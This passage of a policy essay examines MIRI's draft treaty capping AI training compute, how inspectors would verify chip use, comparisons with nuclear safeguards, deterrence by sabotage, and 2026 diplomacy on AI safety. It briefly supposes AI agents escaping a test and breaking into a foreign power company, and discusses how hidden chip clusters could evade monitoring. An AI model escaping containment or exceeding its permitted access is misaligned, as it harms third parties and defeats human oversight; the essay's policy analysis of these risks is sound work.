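The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, has the same limits, and Scher and colleagues kept them in the version for a 2026 conference.

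In the monitored band, a developer would have to show the coalition's staff all its training code and data before starting a run. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be present and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an official whitelist. A university in Ohio would therefore need a Chinese official's signature to train a fairly small language model. The coalition could later pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions, even for runs above the ban threshold, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

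The limit on further training matters most for models whose weights are already public, which people could keep using but could not improve much. The draft doesn't specify how to add up several small runs on the same model, so someone could try to exceed the limit through a series of unmonitored runs, each just under 10^22 FLOP.

This is the reverse of Heim and Koessler's advice to attach only light duties to crude measures. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capability rather than compute, but they think the damage from setting a compute limit too high is so great that it justifies banning many harmless models. That follows if one accepts their view of the danger, but a reader who thinks superintelligence is distant or easy to control has little reason to accept a ban at 10^24.

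The draft also limits hardware and research. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would give the coalition a register of these clusters, listing the chips' type, number, location and, where available, serial numbers. Each country would then update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips 14 days in advance. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

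The research limits cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of training across scattered computers, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The coalition would classify each kind of restricted research as controlled, meaning that officials monitor it, or prohibited. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on a particular application, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal if it did not make AI more capable in general.

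### Who could change the limits

An Executive Council would govern the coalition. The United States and China would be its only members at first, and it could act only when they agreed. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would run the inspections, test models from the monitored band and propose new limits. The body's director-general could change a compute limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

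Either China or the United States could refuse a change, which makes the limits as hard to tighten as to loosen. If new algorithms made training runs of 10^23 FLOP dangerous, either country could block a lower limit after the first month.

Other countries would have no vote. They could recommend amendments, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the council's members agreed on it. France could join the treaty and later be bound by terms it had opposed.

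### What would happen to a country that broke the rules

A country that suspected a violation would first ask the other country to explain, and that country would have five days to respond. If the explanation was not good enough, the council could order a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice. If the council found a violation, it could impose more monitoring, demand that the country give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

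These steps would work against most countries but not against China and the United States, the two that matter most. A challenge inspection needs the agreement of the whole council, and the draft does not bar a suspected member from voting, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. The draft models these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The draft should copy that rule, or at least exclude the suspected member from the vote.

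The draft lets any member act alone if the council is deadlocked. A member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. It would have to limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons and stop once the threat had gone. The council would review the action, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

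The draft presumes that any unauthorised run over its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A country that trained a model with a third of DeepSeek-V3's compute could therefore meet the draft's condition for being attacked, although the attacker would still have to show that force was necessary and proportionate. The legal basis for such an attack is also doubtful. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". A treaty cannot override the Charter, and a country that never signed the treaty has not consented to its terms.

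A country that left the treaty would still face the threat of force. It would have to give 12 months' notice, then disable its large clusters or hand them over.

A company would deal with its own government, which would have to use its own laws to ban the training and punish the research that the treaty forbids. The draft leaves the size of the penalties to each country.

### How inspectors would check

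Inspectors would begin with the supply chain, because few companies make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. Inspectors would compare these companies' sales records with the register. If a country had bought 500,000 chips but registered 450,000, it would have to account for the other 50,000.

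At each declared site, inspectors would then count the chips. They need not look at every one. Suppose a site has registered 10,000 chips and someone has removed 100 of them. If an inspector looks for 300 serial numbers chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is about

1 − (0.99)^300 ≈ 95%

Counting cannot reveal a site that nobody declared. For those, governments would rely on satellites, electricity data and spies, which work much better for large sites than for small ones. An H100 uses about 700 watts. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, which they call realistic but optimistic, the figures are:

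| Number of H100s | Power for the chips alone | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | How hard the site is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | 70 megawatts | 2.8 hours | Easy |
| **10,000** | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| **1,000** | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Unclear |
| **100** | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | Hard |
| **16** | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Very hard |

A site with 100,000 chips needs transmission lines and cooling equipment that a satellite can see, but sixteen chips use about as much power as a home charger for an electric car. The proposal's timetable allows two years to register the smallest clusters, although the treaty text requires them all to be registered within 120 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that finding rogue data centres looks difficult and that governments should track the chips instead.

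The hardest step is checking how the chips are used, because owners may run existing models on them but not train forbidden ones, and both activities use the same hardware. One approach is to slow the connections between chips. Training moves far more data between chips than answering users' questions does, so slow connections make large training runs impractical.

Another approach is for inspectors to make the owner declare every job, then rerun some of them. During a training run, the owner saves copies of the model. An inspector picks one copy at random, runs the declared code on the declared data, and checks whether the result matches the next copy. Yonadav Shavit described a scheme of this kind in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). But the inspectors also have to account for the rest of the chips' time. A site with 100,000 chips could finish a forbidden run in 0.4% of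 a month, so even small gaps in its records would matter.

People are the last source of evidence. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough for officials to interview many of them and notice if some disappear into a secret project. Such a project would also need technicians, builders and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. Member countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

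Much of this is possible now with sales records, satellite images, electricity data, cameras, seals and human inspectors, but governments lack the right to use them in each other's data centres. Reliable monitoring built into the chips does not exist yet. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated in 2024 that it would take two to five years to develop a version that could withstand a capable government trying to cheat in secret, and Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress by late 2025. Until such monitoring exists, inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to stay off.

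*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification, so that one layer may catch cheating that another misses. In August 2026 Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, still listed verification among the technologies the US government should help develop. That seems a good investment even for people who oppose this treaty, since any agreement between rivals will need verification.

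### The comparison with nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has done similar work since 1957. It checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Each country declares its material, and inspectors examine the records, measure samples, and install seals and cameras. The agency monitors over 700 facilities with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Many countries have also accepted a 1997 protocol that lets inspectors look for undeclared material.

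The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. A country may own tonnes of plutonium if inspectors can account for it. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity of plutonium within about a month if it has not been in a reactor since its separation.

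The draft's limit of 16 chips has much the same purpose, because it sets the amount of hardware that inspectors must not lose track of. A monthly check would be far too slow for AI, however, so the draft requires continuous monitoring. A large data centre could complete a forbidden run in a few hours.

The IAEA cannot make a country obey. It has no police, and a government can turn its inspectors away. Its board can declare a country in breach, withdraw technical help and report the case to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The board declared Iran in breach on 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. In both cases, other governments decided how to respond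 to the inspectors' findings.

AI chips, like plutonium and enriched uranium, are expensive, can be made in only a few places, and have both harmless and dangerous uses. But chips give off no radiation for a detector to find, and a developer can rent them from another country. A trained model is also much easier to copy than a bomb, so someone may have already sent the weights elsewhere by the time a government destroys a data centre.

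The amount of compute that matters also changes much faster than the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, which is still measured in kilograms. A compute limit therefore cannot stay fixed for decades, as a significant quantity can.

The draft also goes further than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. Under the draft, America and China would have to open their own best facilities to each other. The closer precedent is START I, the 1991 treaty under which Washington and Moscow cut their nuclear arsenals and carried out hundreds of inspections on each other's territory in the first few years. They managed this after decades of hostility, although counting missiles is easier than determining what a computer has been used for.

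### Would national rules drive development abroad?

Opponents of national rules often claim that strict ones would only move development to another country, which economists call leakage. American developers who left would need enough computing capacity abroad. *AI race needs a brake pedal*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Korea Times, puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. The first two figures match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, which covered only an estimated 10–20% of capacity. The true shares may differ, but the American lead is so large that better data would probably still show it.

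A developer that left America would need to find many chips abroad, and the US government controls exports of the best ones. It can approve exports for projects such as the Abu Dhabi data centre that OpenAI and its partners announced in May 2025, which has a planned capacity of one gigawatt. But it can also attach conditions to such exports, including a compute limit.

Relocating would also do little to help a developer avoid a law that applies to sales, as the EU's does. Europe has few frontier chips, so moving them would change little about anyone's duties. A training ban is easier to escape than a condition on sale because it applies only where the chips or the developer are located.

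The stronger part of the leakage argument is that American companies would stay and foreign ones would overtake them. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused and nobody else did, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. This is plausible for companies that copy, but the effect would shrink as they neared the frontier and had to make their own discoveries.

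MIRI wants a treaty because leakage would be a nearly decisive objection to an American ban that lasted years, though it is a weak objection to testing and security rules that delay a model by a few weeks.

### Certifying countries instead of capping compute

Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues proposed a milder system in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). A new international organisation would set minimum standards for overseeing AI and certify the countries whose laws and enforcement meet them. Countries in the scheme would refuse to import goods that use AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

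Aviation already works a little like this. The FAA assesses whether foreign governments supervise their airlines properly. If a government fails, its airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. The airlines then have a strong reason to press their government to improve.

Certification would work well against a small country that tried to attract AI companies with lax rules, because the companies would lose their customers and their chips. Each country could also choose its own way of meeting the standards, without having foreign inspectors in every data centre. But the scheme concerns civilian AI, so it would not reach a secret military project. It would also be hard to use against the largest powers, because few countries could afford to stop importing everything made with American AI. They would be tempted to certify the United States even if its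 laws fell short of the standards.

### Deterrence without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that governments need to agree on a limit. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that no great power would let a rival gain complete dominance through AI. A threatened power would sabotage the rival's project first, by corrupting a training run, disabling the power supply or, if all else failed, bombing the data centre. Since every power knows this, none has much to gain from trying. The three call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and compare it to nuclear deterrence. To make it more stable, they suggest that governments build data centres far from cities and make clear how they would escalate.

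The idea has the advantage of not requiring any country to sign a treaty. It is also realistic about what deters great powers, and MIRI's draft relies on the same threat when its council is deadlocked.

But nuclear deterrence depends on an event that nobody can miss. A government that planned to sabotage an AI project would have to act before the dangerous model existed, based on a guess about a training run it could not see. The threat would fail if the government acted too late, and acting too early might start a war over an ordinary product. Sabotage may also cause only a short delay. The Stuxnet cyberattack destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium.

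A treaty would reduce guesswork by stating the limit on training compute in advance and letting each side station inspectors at the other's sites. The threat of force would remain, but a government would be less likely to use force by mistake.

### Objections to the treaty

Critics of such treaties worry most about secret projects. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China. A government that hid 10,000 of them could exceed the draft's limit in 28 hours, and inspectors probably wouldn't notice in time.

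This is less alarming than it sounds because the limit is low. A model trained with 10^24 operations is far behind the frontier. To reach 10^26, the same 10,000 chips would have to run for nearly four months, using at least 7 megawatts throughout. Spies, satellites or whistleblowers could reveal them in that time. This is the best argument for setting the limit well below the level that anyone considers dangerous.

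Better algorithms would shrink that margin by about a factor of three a year. The authors would address this with the ban on research. Without it, they say, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

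The research ban fits their aim, but it is the part of the draft least likely to work, because a few people with a whiteboard can start developing a new training method. In the United States, a ban on publishing such ideas would also face a First Amendment challenge. The authors point to American nuclear law, which treats certain information as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, but admit that the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case.

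The draft also has a gap around AI systems that do research. It concentrates on training because in August 2025 existing models did not seem able to speed up AI research much just by running. If they could, the authors write, inspectors would also have to monitor what people use them for, which would be far more intrusive. A year later Fist and colleagues described AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity. Models like these were trained with much more than 10^24 operations, and the draft would let their owners keep running them. A treaty signed now would probably need limits on use that this one only hints at.

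Another objection is that the treaty would concentrate power. Two governments would decide what everyone else may compute, and officials would keep lists of researchers and watch where they work. An authoritarian government could easily misuse such lists. The authors accept this risk but think the present course is worse, because whoever first controlled a superintelligence, perhaps as few as one to ten people, might gain power that nobody could take away. This reply is strong if superintelligence is near, but otherwise the world would get the surveillance with very little protection. Giving other countries a vote on amendments would reduce the danger but slow decisions down.

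The treaty would also mean losing some of AI's benefits. People could still use existing models, and developers could build specialised ones for medicine or industry, but nobody could train a better general-purpose model for years or decades. Any cures or discoveries from such a model would come later or not at all. The authors acknowledge this, along with costs to investors and the loss of America's lead. They argue that a 10% chance of human extinction, a figure they attribute to many experts, would justify these sacrifices.

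A shorter pause would have fewer drawbacks. The paper says five years might reduce the risk substantially but would probably not be enough to learn how to control a superintelligence. It also argues against relying on AI to do this research quickly, because people would have to trust the AI's work before they knew how to make AI trustworthy. Nobody knows how long the problem will take to solve, which is a reason to avoid fixing an end date but also a reason to make governments renew the ban every few years. The draft treaty provides for review conferences every three years, but the ban continues unless both powers agree to lift it.

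Finally, the public may want much milder measures. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll from early October 2026 in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Accepting Chinese inspectors in American data centres goes much further than that. MIRI replies that governments often lack the will to act until a crisis or near miss changes their minds. In the meantime, it suggests smaller steps, such as a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, secure lines between officials, and advance notice of major training runs.

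## What governments have agreed so far

China and the United States have agreed to open a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, which is one of the smaller steps that MIRI suggests. Other governments have signed appeals and held meetings. But apart from the EU's AI Act, no international law sets a threshold for frontier models.

News reports often use "agreement" for three different things: calls for someone to act, dialogues in which governments commit to keep talking, and binding commitments that oblige governments to do something under international law. Some older treaties bind governments whatever tools they use. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, bans making biological weapons with or without AI, but it does not restrict AI models that could help someone make them.

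### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it. The United States signed under President Biden but does not have to apply the treaty unless it ratifies it. China took no part in the negotiations.

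Article 16 of the convention requires each country to have measures for identifying, assessing and reducing the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each country must also consider whether it needs a moratorium or ban on certain uses, but it decides for itself which uses, if any. The convention sets no thresholds, specifies no fines, and does not mention training compute or frontier models.

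The convention also leaves governments a lot of freedom in how they regulate companies. A country must apply the convention's rules to its public authorities, but it may use "other appropriate measures" for private developers. National defence is exempt. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention therefore would not normally cover a model in development, though a government could argue that it covers a test in which agents break into other people's computers.

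At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies made their own commitments, and 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop proposals for thresholds before the next summit. That summit, held in Paris in February 2025, produced none. The United States and Britain did not sign its closing statement.

### Calls for red lines and for an agency

In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people called for an international agreement on "red lines", meaning things AI must never do or be used to do. The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks governments to reach the agreement by the end of 2026 and to give it "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 people have now signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's head of information security. More than 90 organisations have also signed, including Z.ai, a Chinese developer.

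The campaign does not endorse any particular red line, but it gives examples. One is a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Governments could adopt this ban now, because it restricts their own conduct and requires no model testing. Another is a ban on the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. This ban needs a capability threshold, so someone would have to write the tests, run them and decide what counts as a failure.

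The signatories are individuals and organisations, not governments. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) described it as unlikely that the United States and China would enact such limits. There is still no agreement, with less than a month until the deadline.

Governments came closest to an answer on 21 September 2026, when Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a statement that 22 leaders had signed. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists among them the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, along with the president of the European Commission. Nine more countries soon joined, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*.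 The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent at the launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

The statement asks UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The leaders do not define the thresholds, and the only consequence they state for crossing one is that states would meet. They also ask companies for "mandatory" testing before release, although only a government can make a test mandatory for every developer.

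AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objects that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. It wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison sentences or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. This is good advice for hacking, which is already illegal, but it would do less about a model that has not yet harmed anyone, especially outside the EU.

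Since the launch, the leaders have concentrated on an easier task, sharing reports of AI incidents. They discussed this at a follow-up meeting on 28 October, where Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that interested countries start with a pilot scheme. He wants it to cover near misses as well as actual harm, as aviation reporting does. Two weeks earlier, about 400 scientists had signed a letter calling for an international body to keep a register of incidents and set standards for containing AI systems with strong hacking skills, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures. Even if he is right, a register would be useful because engineers learn from each other's failures.

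France issued its own appeal, the Paris Call, on 9 November. Under it, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, promised to disclose known risks and to build in ways of shutting their models down. A public directory would list non-sensitive test results. The French government announced no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). CeSIA, a French safety group that helped organise the red-lines campaign, complained that the text lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

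The UN General Assembly launched its own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in September 2025. Its co-chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia. The forum includes nearly every government but cannot impose rules on any of them.

### What the United States and China agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks on 20 September 2026, and President Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington a few days later. The White House said the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next high-level exchange on risks and benefits due by November (*US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026)). It also said both sides would use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). China's statement instead calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune,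 *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026)).

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick call through an incident channel could stop them from retaliating. But the US government would need to know what had happened, and developers have sometimes been slow to find out what their own agents were doing.

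Neither government has announced anything that would limit training, require models to pass a test or let inspectors in. The talks leave America's controls on chip exports in place.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gave a more general account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

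If Bessent's account is right, this is the closest the two powers have come to a shared red line. It goes further than Biden and Xi's agreement in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But it covers how armed forces use AI, so a company could train and sell any model without breaching it. The phrase "major military actions" is also vague, and neither country has a way to check what the other's forces do.

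The leaders' talks in Shenzhen may count as the exchange due by November, since AI was on the agenda, but there is no public sign of a separate session of the new dialogue. On the day of the summit, the two governments still had to settle how the incident channel would work, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

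### Why both powers distrust global limits

Trump has ruled out an international regulator, telling Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). A year earlier, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The administration opposes international regulation mainly to preserve America's lead.

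A country with most of the world's AI computing capacity would give up more than others under a common limit, and governments with no frontier developers of their own might outvote it. This is a real objection to a body with power over American companies, but not to shared incident reports or common test methods, both of which the administration has accepted with China.

Chinese officials suspect that American calls to slow down are a coordinated attempt to stop China from catching up, according to an opinion piece in Observer. The suspicion is understandable, because a pause that began while American companies were ahead would preserve their lead, and Amodei, who called for a slower pace, also wants tighter controls on chips going to China. He may be sincere about safety and still want America to stay ahead. To persuade China, the United States would probably have to give up some advantage,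 such as by allowing inspections of its own data centres or giving China access to more chips.

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, based in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and technical standards and help developing countries build their AI industries. President Xi Jinping has since promoted open-source AI as an alternative to expensive Western systems. In 2026 he offered developing countries support, warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

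The Shanghai proposal, as China announced it, contains no threshold at which a developer would have to stop. Its emphasis on access appeals to countries that fear being left behind, and the leaders' call of September 2026 also warns against widening the gap between countries. But if cooperation means publishing the weights of ever stronger models, later limits will be harder to enforce.

### Could middle powers make safety a condition of sale?

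Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr think other countries can act without waiting for the two largest powers. In a Project Syndicate article, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release testing and independent audits. The countries would also share laboratories and incident reports.

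PYMNTS gives no figure for how much of a developer's revenue this could reach, but a rough estimate is possible. On the International Monetary Fund's 2025 estimates, the EU and the five other countries produce about $33 trillion a year. The world outside China, where the leading American developers sell very little, produces about $95 trillion. If spending on AI followed the size of economies, the coalition's share would be

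33 / 95 ≈ 35%

The true share is probably lower because American businesses spend heavily on AI. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned 51% of its revenue outside the United States in 2024, mostly from advertising, and that figure covers every other country. A quarter to a third is a reasonable guess for the coalition's share.

Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, 30% of it in those countries. Leaving those markets would cost it $6 billion a year. Waiting two months for tests before releasing a model there would cost at most $1 billion, even if customers there bought nothing in the meantime, so the developer would almost certainly accept the tests.

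Refusing to admit a model would have much less effect. The developer could still train it, use it internally and earn $14 billion a year selling it everywhere else. People in the coalition would also remain at risk, since a criminal in another country could use the model to attack a hospital in Brazil. The coalition can therefore use market access to get developers to test their models better, but not to prevent a dangerous model from existing.

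LaForge and Orr's proposal, as summarised, does not include a threshold either. The coalition could use the EU's figure of 10^25 operations to decide which models need testing, because the largest developers already have to count operations for Europe. Its members would then need common capability tests and an agreement to accept each other's results, so that developers did not have to repeat the tests in every country. Setting pass marks would be the hardest part. The EU has not set any, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the Paris meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models.

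Developers could respond by delaying models in the coalition's countries or selling weaker versions there. Meta, for example, withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024, citing uncertainty about regulation. Developers could also try to split the coalition by promising a data centre to whichever government relaxed its terms. The coalition may also be hard to assemble, since Japan, India, South Korea and Brazil were not among the first signatories of the leaders' call.

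Washington's response is the bigger problem. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and chip restrictions against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* points out that the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using them. If a coalition threatened to refuse American models, the US government might cut off its access first. The government can also obstruct testing, as it did until October 2026 by blocking American developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models.

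Some middle powers could retaliate. The Netherlands could withhold ASML's chip-printing machines, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that advanced AI chips need. But American rules already cover some chip equipment made abroad, and a trade war over components would also hurt the Netherlands and South Korea.

Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, considers the whole strategy close to untenable. He argues that outside attempts to influence American development are already failing, and uses the EU's AI Act as his main example. In *The Race Worth Winning* (2026), he and Dean Ball argued that middle powers should compete on using AI well in their own economies and governments. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that great powers cannot credibly verify each other's claims about AI, so technologically capable countries can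 gain influence by running certification and audits that both sides accept.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which already requires outside evaluation in most cases. Middle powers cannot force American companies to stop, as Leicht argues, but a coalition that asked for little more than the Code requires would give the US government less reason to retaliate and developers little reason to leave.

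### The Geneva summit

The next large meeting on the subject is the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, part of the series that began in Britain in 2023. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to arrive with a common safety agenda and to agree there on red lines for developing frontier models. Wong's incident-reporting pilot could have some results by then if countries start it soon. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and plans to make AI a priority for the group, which includes the United States and China.

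Summit declarations do not normally bind anyone. If the coalition agreed to make testing a condition of sale, each member would still have to write that requirement into its own law. The EU could do so for 27 countries at once by amending the AI Act, but the other members would need separate legislation.
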